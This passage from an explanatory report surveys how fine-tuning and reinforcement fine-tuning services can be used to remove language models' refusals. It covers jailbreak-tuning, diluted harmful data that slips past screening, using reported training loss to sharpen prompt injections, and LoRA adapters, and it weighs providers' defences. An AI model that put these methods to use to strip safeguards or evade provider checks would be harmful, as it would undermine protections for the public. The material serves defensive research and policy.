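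The study tested no Gemini model newer than 2.0 Flash, although Google has since let customers tune newer ones. In several cases, the newer models it tested were more vulnerable than the older ones, which is a reason for concern about their successors, but the study did not test those. The researchers told some of the affected companies about their findings before publication, and those companies may have tightened their screening since.

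### What screening is worth

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that checking training examples one at a time is fundamentally limited because harmless-looking data can still teach a model harmful behaviour.

Providers still have reason to check training data. Murphy and colleagues tried the attacks that Qi and colleagues and another group had published in 2023 and found that they no longer worked on current services. The ten-example job that cost less than $0.20 in 2023 would now fail. Amazon's screening also blocked the plain harmful data for Claude 3 Haiku and rejected a mixture that OpenAI's had accepted, so the researchers had to prepare another.

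Screening can also make a successful attack less effective. Using the diluted file lowered the attack's score on Gemini 1.5 Flash by around half the StrongREJECT scale. Better-hidden attacks tend to lose further effectiveness. A more covert method that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 took five rounds of training and left GPT-4 markedly less harmful than jailbreak-tuning did. Attacks that disguised the text itself also produced poorer answers than their low refusal rates suggested. Murphy and colleagues expect this loss of answer quality to shrink as models become more capable.

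Getting past the checks still takes little extra money or time. Almost anyone can spare fifty dollars and an afternoon, and for GPT-4.1 the researchers needed ten minutes of work and less than an hour in total. Most of the difficulty is in finding a method that passes, and the next attacker can read about it. Screening therefore stops people who upload openly harmful files but does much less to delay a skilled attacker.

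Providers could probably check training data better than they did in 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that work well as prompts also tend to work well in training, though they had few data points. If that holds, a provider could find the most dangerous wording by prompting the model instead of fine-tuning it, then search uploaded files for that wording. But if a model can learn from ten harmful examples, the filter has to catch almost all of them, and a filter that strict will reject more files like Ayala's.

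## Epochs, learning rate and batch size

After a training file passes the provider's checks, the number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size largely determine how much the model can change. A person with downloaded weights can try any combination, while a customer of a hosted service must stay within the provider's ranges.

### How far training can move the weights

The number of training examples, the number of epochs and the batch size determine the number of training steps. With 1,000 examples, 3 epochs and a batch size of 8, a job takes 1,000 × 3 / 8 = 375 steps.

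How strictly the learning rate η limits each step depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Under the simplest rule, which moves each weight by η times its gradient, a gradient ten times as large gives a step ten times as long. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which removes this dependence. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

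|Δ| = η × |m| / √v

If a weight's gradient stays at 0.02, m and √v are both 0.02, and the weight moves by η each step. It would also move by η if the gradient stayed at 200. If the gradient keeps switching between 0.02 and −0.02, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

*Adam* (2014), which introduced the Adam optimizer, explains that the learning rate η is roughly the largest step a weight can take. A weight whose gradient has long been zero and then jumps can move further, by about 3.2η in one step with the usual averaging constants.

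Over a whole job of T steps, the limits add up:

movement of any one weight ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

If the learning rate stays at 0.00001 for all 375 steps, no weight moves by much more than 0.00375. Most move much less because some of their steps cancel out.

Raising the batch size from 8 to 64 cuts the job to about 47 steps, which lowers this limit by a factor of eight. The actual movement probably falls by less, because a gradient averaged over 64 examples is less noisy, so successive steps cancel each other out less.

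The sum limits how far the weights move, but a provider can't use it to predict how much the model's behaviour will change. Small coordinated changes to many of a model's billions of weights can have a large effect. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 by Qi and colleagues took only five steps.

### What a learning-rate multiplier hides

A customer who sets a multiplier m controls only one factor in the sum of learning rates:

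η₁ + … + η_T = m × η_base × (s₁ + … + s_T)

Here η_base is the provider's base learning rate, and s₁ to s_T, each between 0 and 1, are the schedule, which raises or lowers the rate during training. Over 375 steps, the schedule adds up to 375 if the rate stays constant and about 188 if it falls linearly to zero, so the same multiplier allows half as much movement in the second case.

OpenAI's reference for fine-tuning jobs has no setting for the base learning rate, the schedule or the optimiser. Without knowing these, a customer can't calculate how far the weights could move, or even be sure that the limit for Adam applies. OpenAI could also lower the base rate for an easily damaged model without changing any published range.

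An attacker does not need these numbers. Doubling the multiplier doubles the sum whatever the base rate is, and the attacker can test the finished model to see whether the change was large enough. On a hosted service, however, each attempt requires another fine-tuning job, which the provider can see.

Preventing customers from choosing the optimiser probably does little for safety, because an attacker can do nearly as well with a provider's sensible default. When Hossain and colleagues allowed two optimisers besides AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in their attack on an open Llama model, AdamW still gave the best results.

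### Why a cap on epochs does not cap steps

A limit on epochs allows more training steps when the training file is longer. AWS limits fine-tuning of its Nova models to five epochs, which at a batch size of 8 allows 625 steps with 1,000 examples and 12,500 with 20,000. Smaller batches also allow more steps. At a batch size of one, 1,000 examples allow 5,000 steps.

If a provider capped only the number of steps, an attacker could compensate by raising the learning rate, since half as many steps at twice the rate give the same sum of learning rates over all steps. To limit how far the weights move, the provider would have to cap that sum across all jobs on the same model.

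A cap on training steps would have to be very low to stop harmful fine-tuning on its own. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, within 16 steps of fine-tuning. At a batch size of 8, a 16-step cap would let an honest customer with 1,000 examples train on only about an eighth of them.

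### How the settings affect refusals

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most studies ran each experiment once with fixed hyperparameters because of the cost, and that very few had explored the learning rate or the optimiser.

Studies conflict on how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. Qi and colleagues reported a slightly lower harmfulness rate after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that harmfulness tended to rise with more epochs. Later tests on open models by Murphy and colleagues support Lyu and colleagues' finding.

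The evidence on the learning rate is more consistent. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) studies fine-tuning on harmless examples selected because they damage safety. The models became more harmful as the learning rate rose, until the effect levelled off, and the paper suggests a conservative rate as a simple defence. Harmfulness was highest at moderate batch sizes. This result is hard to interpret because changing the batch size also changes the number of training steps when the file and number of epochs are fixed.

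*DataRx* (2026) compares two learning rates, one ten times the other, on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models trained for ordinary tasks. The higher rate weakened the safety of all three models considerably more on most tasks. Mistral started with the weakest safety and lost much of it even at the lower rate. A learning-rate limit that protects one model may therefore be too high for another.

### TamperBench's search over settings

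TamperBench, a toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, measures how far an attacker can get by choosing the settings freely. The researchers used it on 21 open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

Each model underwent nine attacks. Two trained the model on harmful examples, one by updating every weight and the other through an adapter. Two more did the same with harmless text from books. Another used harmful examples translated into French, and three were forms of jailbreak-tuning. The last attack changed the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

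For each combination of model and attack, a search program made 40 attempts. Each time, it trained the model with different settings, measured its StrongREJECT score and general ability, and used the results to choose the next settings. The learning rate could vary by a factor of a thousand, and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024. The researchers skipped this search for the attack on internal representations because each run required seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

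They then kept the most harmful attempt that stayed within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. Each model's worst-case score, the highest under any of the nine attacks, was above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 across all 21.

Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before the attack, so its score of 0.90 afterwards is partly due to weak safety training. The smallest models refused about as often as the larger ones but scored lower, mainly because their answers were worse.

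The search also slightly favours the attacker. Taking the best of 40 scores on one benchmark selects for lucky results as well as good settings. The ability test used 560 questions, so a score of 45% is uncertain by about four points either way. A 10% loss from 45% is only 4.5 points, so some of the models that passed may really have lost more than the limit. But these errors are far too small to explain scores of 0.8 or more in models that had mostly refused before.

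Larger models were no harder to attack. In searches of 30 attempts with only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both somewhat higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

Most of the defended models did no better than ordinary ones. The main exception was trained with TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe afterwards. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and the model still refused 38% of harmful requests after the attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended version. But even before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

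Hossain and colleagues also ported seven defences into the toolkit and applied each to three models, using the settings its developers recommended. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

These failures are partly due to how researchers had previously tested the defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

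An attacker with the weights can run such a search in private. On a hosted service, 40 attempts at the $50 average that Murphy and colleagues paid would cost about $2,000. If each job took 1.5 to 4 hours, running them one after another would take 60 to 160 hours. A determined attacker could manage this, but every file would have to pass screening, and the provider could notice the series of similar jobs.

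### An attack with fewer steps and less harmful data

Several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tested a restricted attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples in the training data. This roughly resembles an attack through a service that caps the length of training and screens out most harmful data. However, they ran it on open models with 8 billion parameters, not through a real service. No provider screened the data or checked the finished model, and the search program could still vary the learning rate.

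They first searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, then adjusted the settings of two defences to resist that version. Finally, they searched again for the best attack on each defended model, both with and without the restrictions, so the attacker could adapt to the defence.

One of the defences, Booster, changes safety training so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning makes less progress. The other, TAR-V, is a variant of TAR that simulates one attack step during safety training instead of 64.

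| Defence | Model | StrongREJECT score after the restricted attack, before tuning the defence | After tuning the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The "before" scores apparently come from the same defences at their default settings, though the paper's wording is not entirely clear. If so, the table shows how much tuning improves a defence, not the full benefit of having one.

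Under the unrestricted attack, which also trained through an adapter, every combination of model and defence scored 0.82 or more, with or without tuning. The defences made a real difference only when the attacker had few steps and little harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tightened both limits at once, so a provider can't tell from their results which limit mattered more.

The restrictions were also tighter than those Murphy and colleagues faced on real services. If the restricted attack used batches of 16, as the main experiments did, its 64 steps covered about 1,024 examples, of which about 20 were harmful. Murphy and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples for three epochs, for a total of 300 exposures to harmful examples. A provider would need much stricter limits than those services had in 2025 to get the benefit in the table.

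Tuning the defences also reduced the damage they did to the model's general ability in five of six cases. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 percentage points at its default settings and by 8 after tuning. An 8-point drop is still a large loss for honest customers, who would get the weaker model too.

### Learning from the reported loss

An attacker can also use training settings to learn about a closed model. Providers report the loss, which reflects the probability the model assigns to the example answers, so that customers can see whether a job is going well. At an ordinary learning rate, the model changes while the service measures its loss. If the rate is close to zero, the weights barely change, so the reported loss describes the original closed model.

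Attackers can use such probabilities to improve adversarial prompts, so some providers had removed or restricted them in their ordinary APIs. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini still gave a noisy version of the same information.

They used it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that somebody else's model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs the fine-tuning service only to prepare the text, then uses that text against the ordinary model that other people use. The attack doesn't require removing any safety training, so a test of the fine-tuned model would find nothing wrong.

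The researchers tested 40 hidden instructions from a public benchmark and counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the instruction without warning the user.

| Model | Original instructions | Improved with random numbers in place of the loss | Improved with the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

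The middle column is the fair comparison because it shows how much the rest of the method achieved without any information from Google's service. With only 40 instructions, these figures are imprecise, but the reported loss added about 21 percentage points on both models.

The information was less useful against a newer model. Text prepared on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for text prepared with random numbers. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be better at following instructions, including hidden ones.

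Google charged nothing for the attack's training jobs, and the other costs of all the experiments totaled less than $10. Preparing the text for one instruction took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate on its Gemini API for developers from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.001, and the minimum batch size from 1 to 4. The model now changes during training because of the higher rate, and an attacker can no longer match a reported loss to a single example because of the larger batches. The researchers couldn't check whether Google had also raised the minimum on Vertex AI, its separate service for businesses.

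Around January 2025, OpenAI began rejecting learning-rate multipliers below 0.00001, after accepting values as small as 10⁻³¹. Labunets and colleagues had not reported anything to the company and don't know why it made the change. OpenAI's reference still gives the lower limit only as "above zero", so the range a service enforces can be narrower than the one it documents. There may also be an undocumented upper limit.

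### Whether providers should fix the settings

Labunets and colleagues doubt that removing customers' control over the settings will work as a general defence, because honest developers need that control too. The best learning rate varies with the size of the dataset, and low rates often make training more stable. The researchers add that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, so making the service less useful might make it unprofitable.

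Their objection is weak against limits on extreme values. Training at a rate of 10⁻⁴⁵ leaves a model unchanged, so hardly any honest customer would miss that option. A minimum learning rate interferes with honest customers' training only when it is close to the rates people actually use.

A low maximum learning rate would be worse for customers, because most of them would get a less accurate model. In the *DataRx* experiments, the higher learning rate did more damage to safety but also gave better accuracy on most of the tasks the customer would care about.

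By limiting the learning rate and number of epochs, the provider could make other defences more reliable. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that defences fail at a high learning rate or after many epochs, whether the developer applies them before release or during fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two methods that add safety examples to the customer's data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that models quickly became more harmful outside it. AsFT's own method, which restricts the directions in which training can move the weights, worked across a wider range.

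A provider can restrict every fine-tuning job to settings under which its defence works, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot. OpenAI already chooses the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate multiplier by default, so making that default compulsory would not affect customers who never change these settings.

Fixed settings alone would still not be enough, because the attacks by Murphy and colleagues took three epochs, which is normal for an honest job. A provider would also need a defence that works within those limits, and would have to test the combination on each model. Tuned Booster almost stopped the restricted attack on Qwen3-8B, but the score on Llama-3-8B-Base was still 0.41.

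## Low-rank adapters compared with updating every parameter

A provider that has fixed the learning rate and the number of steps must still decide which weights training can change. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Customers of a service that trains only adapters, such as Tinker, can therefore adjust far fewer parameters than someone who retrains every weight of a downloaded model.

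### How LoRA works

A language model's layers contain large matrices of weights. The model multiplies a list of numbers x by such a matrix W and passes on the result. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and adding the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, or adapter size, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes A and B and leaves W fixed.

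Full-parameter training can adjust all 16,777,216 values in a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A rank-16 adapter instead trains two smaller matrices, A and B, which have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 values each, or 131,072 together. That is 0.8% as many.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every value in it, but the rank limits how varied the change can be. At rank 16, multiplying the input x by A reduces it to 16 numbers. B uses these numbers to mix 16 fixed patterns, and the model adds the result to W's usual output. At rank 1, the adapter measures one feature of the input and adds one pattern, scaled by that measurement. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) found that the changes LoRA learns are often much simpler than the chosen rank allows.

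A low rank does not keep the change small, however. Each value in the added matrix is α/r times a sum of r products. If no value in A is larger than a and no value in B is larger than b, the most that any weight can change is

(α/r) × r × a × b = αab

A provider that lowers the adapter's rank, for example from 16 to 1, restricts the kinds of change a customer can make, but any single weight can still change by as much as before.

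### Why hosts like adapters

Hosts have good economic reasons to use LoRA. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully retrained copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with 100 small adapters would need about 354 gigabytes. LoRA also cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Tinker's operator Thinking Machines, notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory and answer requests for different customers' models in the same batch. Full-parameter training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA training needs only slightly more than running it.

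### How well adapters remove refusals

The limit on what an adapter can learn gives refusals almost no protection. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues trained 21 open models on harmful examples using both methods. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full-parameter training, a negligible difference.

Thinking Machines searched for good settings separately for each method, which a fair comparison requires. In its experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training, so a test that used the same rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. For the same reason, a provider that limits the learning rate as a safety measure would need a different limit for each method.

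Adapters also work on large models. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA training to reach scores of 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

This weakness has been known since 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish attacked what was then the most capable open model, using one graphics card and spending less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the retrained one refused 5 (0.6%). When they added 103 requests about copyright, a topic missing from their training data, the refusal rate rose only to 1.9%. Scores on two general benchmarks rose by about one percentage point.

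Lermen and colleagues counted refusals but did not score answer quality, so their figures probably overstate the attack somewhat. The later result on Llama 3 is a StrongREJECT score, which does not have this problem.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compares LoRA with full-parameter training on models that take images as well as text, using identical data that included a few harmful examples. The LoRA models complied with more harmful requests than the fully trained ones, though the two were about equally helpful. With the harmful examples removed, the two methods gave similar results. The paper suggests that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, including harmful data.

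### Why a small change is enough

An attacker usually needs to make a model use what it learned in pre-training, rather than teach it much that is new. This change is simple enough for a small adapter to make, especially because refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activations.

Several findings fit this explanation. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals while the model's internal state still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. That distinction apparently no longer reliably leads to a refusal.

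Safety training may also be a fairly simple change to a model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends doing it with a LoRA adapter because this takes little compute and preserves general performance. *LSSF* (2026) isolates a few low-rank components of a safety-trained model's weights and adds them to other models. Adding them made models safer after both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. It is therefore unsurprising that a similarly small change can remove refusals.

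By a rough calculation, even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, could store a hundred harmful answers more than a hundred times over. Thinking Machines cites research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits. A hundred harmful answers of 500 tokens each would take about 50,000 bits.

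Thinking Machines found that, with the α/r scaling, models learned at almost the same speed at every rank early in training, and differences appeared only later. Because harmful fine-tuning can succeed in a few steps, offering only small adapters would probably give a provider little protection against it.

### When an adapter runs out of room

Full-parameter training should have an advantage when the model has a lot to learn. To find out when this advantage appears, Thinking Machines compared full-parameter training with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case.

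On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA matched full-parameter training. As training went on, the adapters kept learning but fell behind, starting with those of the lowest rank. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full-parameter training, whatever the rank.

In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters performed as well as updating every parameter. The score for an answer conveys only about one bit, however long the answer is. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, so the scores conveyed about 320,000 bits in total, far less than a rank-1 adapter can hold.

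Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and so has an interest in this result, but its study also reports where LoRA does worse. The study measured ordinary learning and did not test safety. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures, so models that match on one test may differ on another.

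By the same rough calculation, a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, with about 44 million parameters, could store about 88 million bits. Memorising 150 million tokens of unfamiliar text could take up to 150 million bits, which is too much for that adapter but only a small part of what all 8 billion parameters could store. This comparison probably overstates the adapter's disadvantage, because a model can learn the facts in a text without memorising its wording.

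### Teaching a model what it never learned

An attacker would need to teach the model that much only if it lacked the knowledge already. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. Their strongest filter discarded about 8% of the pre-training documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

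The filtered models were then trained on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in two passes over the same documents, to try to restore the missing knowledge. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training.

Two of the four attack runs on each model updated every weight, and two trained LoRA adapters. O'Brien and colleagues report only the average and spread of all four runs, so their published results can't show whether adapters are worse at teaching missing knowledge. It is still reasonable to expect full-parameter training to do this better.

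Training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. This showed that circuit breaking had only hidden the harmful knowledge. The same training did not restore that knowledge in the filtered models because they had never learned it.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. If they are right, an attacker trying to teach a model such information would find the lack of data a bigger obstacle than having to use an adapter.

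Later experiments on smaller models, which used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, had mixed results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Restoring a 1.8-billion-parameter model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much training after this filtering as after unlearning.

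Undoing data filtering can take very little training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about 1 billion parameters. After training on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. When they also trained the model against medical text during pre-training, recovery took 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as much but still very little.

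These figures don't necessarily contradict the much greater resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical writing, and a model gets better at this as it picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested specialised facts with multiple-choice questions. A small unfiltered model also knows little medicine, so a filtered model can match it more easily.

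Filtering has two further weaknesses. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an attacker who has the right documents may not need to teach the model anything. Filtering also does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text, and it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered one. They suggest that filtering can keep precise knowledge out of a model but can't stop it from learning a general tendency to comply, because learning that doesn't require any particular facts.

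### What each kind of user can choose

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service may not know whether it trains adapters or updates every parameter. Google's adapter-size setting for Gemini implies that it trains adapters, but the settings that OpenAI and AWS document don't indicate the method. Although LoRA's savings make it a likely choice for any host, a customer who receives only a model identifier can't check. Murphy and colleagues couldn't check either when they removed refusals from OpenAI's models. The method hardly matters for removing refusals, but it could matter if the developer had filtered the pre-training data and the customer wanted to restore the missing knowledge.

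Someone with the weights can choose the method, the rank and the layers to train. The choice of layers can matter more than adapter size. Hu and colleagues added adapters only to a model's attention matrices, which combine information from different parts of the text. Thinking Machines got better results from adapters on the other large matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. A host that trained only the attention matrices might slow an attacker down, but it would also give honest customers worse models.

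The choice of optimizer made little difference to attacks on refusals in TamperBench, but it can affect how quickly a model regains filtered knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi found that recovery was slower when the attacker used a different optimizer from the one used in pre-training. On a hosted service the provider chooses the optimizer, while an attacker with the weights can try several.

People with the weights can also merge an adapter into the model by calculating W + (α/r)BA and saving the result. They can then train a new adapter on the merged model. Two rounds at rank 16 can add up to a change of rank 32, and 256 rounds could in principle produce any change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Lermen and colleagues hoped that developers might one day guarantee a model's safety against LoRA training up to a certain rank. Such a guarantee could help a host that enforces the limit, as long as repeated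 jobs keep training the same adapter. It would not stop someone who can merge adapters or choose a higher rank.

Adapters are also easy to share. *Badllama 3* (2024) points out that once one person has removed the safety training from an open model, anyone else with a copy of the model can remove it too by attaching an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes. An attacker who fine-tunes a closed model has no such file to share.

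## Reinforcement fine-tuning with a customer's reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) replaces the customer's example answers with a grader that scores the model's own answers. A hostile customer can therefore try to remove a model's refusals without uploading any harmful answers.

### How scores change the model

For each prompt x, the model writes several answers y, the grader gives each one a score R(x, y), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, it tries to maximise

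E[R(x, y)] − β · KL

Here E[R(x, y)] is the average score of the current model's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty described earlier for Tinker.

If training could maximise this quantity exactly, each answer's final probability would be proportional to

p(y | x; θ₀) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. Suppose a customer gives a score of 1 to answers in verse and 0 to all others, and the original model writes verse once in a thousand answers. With β = 0.1, the odds of verse rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model writes verse about 96% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds rise only about sevenfold, and verse stays below 1%. A strong penalty could protect refusals in the same way.

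In practice, training approaches this result in small steps. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes the advantage normalisation described for Tinker and also divides by the standard deviation, so each answer's advantage is

A = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The update resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own better answers, but it also makes the worse ones less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can usefully push an answer's probability.

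If all four answers score 0, none is better than the average, so training has nothing to reinforce. RFT therefore works only if the model already produces the rewarded behaviour some of the time. OpenAI tells customers that RFT cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task.

Rare successes can still be enough to train on. If 1% of answers succeed, about 4% of groups of four contain a success, and about 15% of groups of sixteen do. A lone success also gets more weight than one of several in the same group. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the successful answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each.

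### What the provider can inspect

An attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning has to write harmful answers or get them from another model. With RFT, the grader only has to recognise the answers the attacker wants, which is usually easier than writing them.

The provider has less to read, because an RFT file contains prompts and any reference values the grader needs. Openly harmful prompts would still stand out, and OpenAI screens the file automatically when a job starts. But the prompts alone don't show what the customer wants the model to learn. A developer who wants a model to refuse more reliably could upload the same dangerous requests as an attacker, and OpenAI's guide lists safety among the goals customers can train for. The two jobs would differ only in their graders, so a provider has to check the prompts and the grader together.

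RFT also gives the provider some new evidence of what the customer wants, because the model writes its answers on the provider's machines during training and the grader scores them. A provider could read a sample of the high-scoring answers and stop the job if they were harmful, even if the grader's code were too obscure to interpret.

### OpenAI's service and its limits

OpenAI offers five kinds of grader. The first compares the answer with a reference text using a simple string check, and the second measures the similarity between the two. The third runs the customer's Python code, the fourth uses a model to score the answer, and the fifth combines other graders through a formula. Together they can score most tasks that consist of one question and one answer.

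OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service had much tighter limits in other respects in mid-2025, shortly after it opened to all developers. Customers could train only o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They could use only certain OpenAI models as graders, and could not use fine-tuned models. Python graders had no internet access and could not call a model.

Each task was a single turn, so customers could not train a model to hold a conversation or act step by step in an environment. OpenAI's guide now explains how to score a model's tool calls, but scoring a call is different from training the model through a long task in which it sees each result and decides what to do next.

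By default, even customers in a high usage tier could start only four jobs a day. At that rate, a search of 40 attempts, like those in TamperBench, would take ten days. Training cost $100 an hour, and even a very small job took about two hours, mostly because of the preparation and checks before and after training.

Customers also had to verify their organisation, which meant someone had to upload photographs of their ID and face. This makes it harder for a banned attacker to return under another name.

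OpenAI moderates RFT jobs by default and runs its 13-category safety test on the finished models. A customer can pause a job to try the partly trained model, but OpenAI screens that version for safety first. A training file can hold up to 50,000 examples, far more than an attacker needs.

### Where customers can still use the method

Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI may already have ended, ahead of the platform's closing date in January. The guide still lists only o4-mini, and according to a thread on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that model was already due to shut down later in 2026. If OpenAI kept to that date, reinforcement fine-tuning will lose its only model before the platform closes.

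Microsoft's Foundry platform supports RFT for o4-mini and for a newer model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but Microsoft restricts GPT-5 training to customers it invites. To train GPT-5, an attacker would need an invitation or control of an invited customer's account.

Foundry's graders resemble OpenAI's. Python graders run without network access for at most two minutes, and Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as graders in April. The platform automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills but hardly restrains a well-funded attacker.

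Microsoft is also testing a grader that runs outside its platform. During training, Foundry sends the model's answers to an address the customer chooses and receives scores back. This helps honest customers whose grading needs private data or another programming language. But Microsoft can't read the grader's code, and the customer could change that code during the job. To judge such a grader, the provider would have to look at which answers it rewards.

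Amazon Bedrock launched reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025 with one model, Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only that model and two open models added in February 2026. Customers can write their own scoring code for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, or have a model hosted on Bedrock judge the answers (AWS, *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*).

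Amazon also sells training for tasks with many turns, but not through Bedrock. AWS News' *Reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon Nova* (2026) lists four levels of service, including Bedrock, which is fully managed, and Nova Forge, which supports agents that work through a task in many steps. The single-turn limit therefore doesn't apply to every closed model.

### Rewarding bad advice on o3-mini

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when a grader rewards the wrong thing. They used an internal version of the company's RFT service to train o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and a version of o3-mini whose earlier training was similar but left out the safety data.

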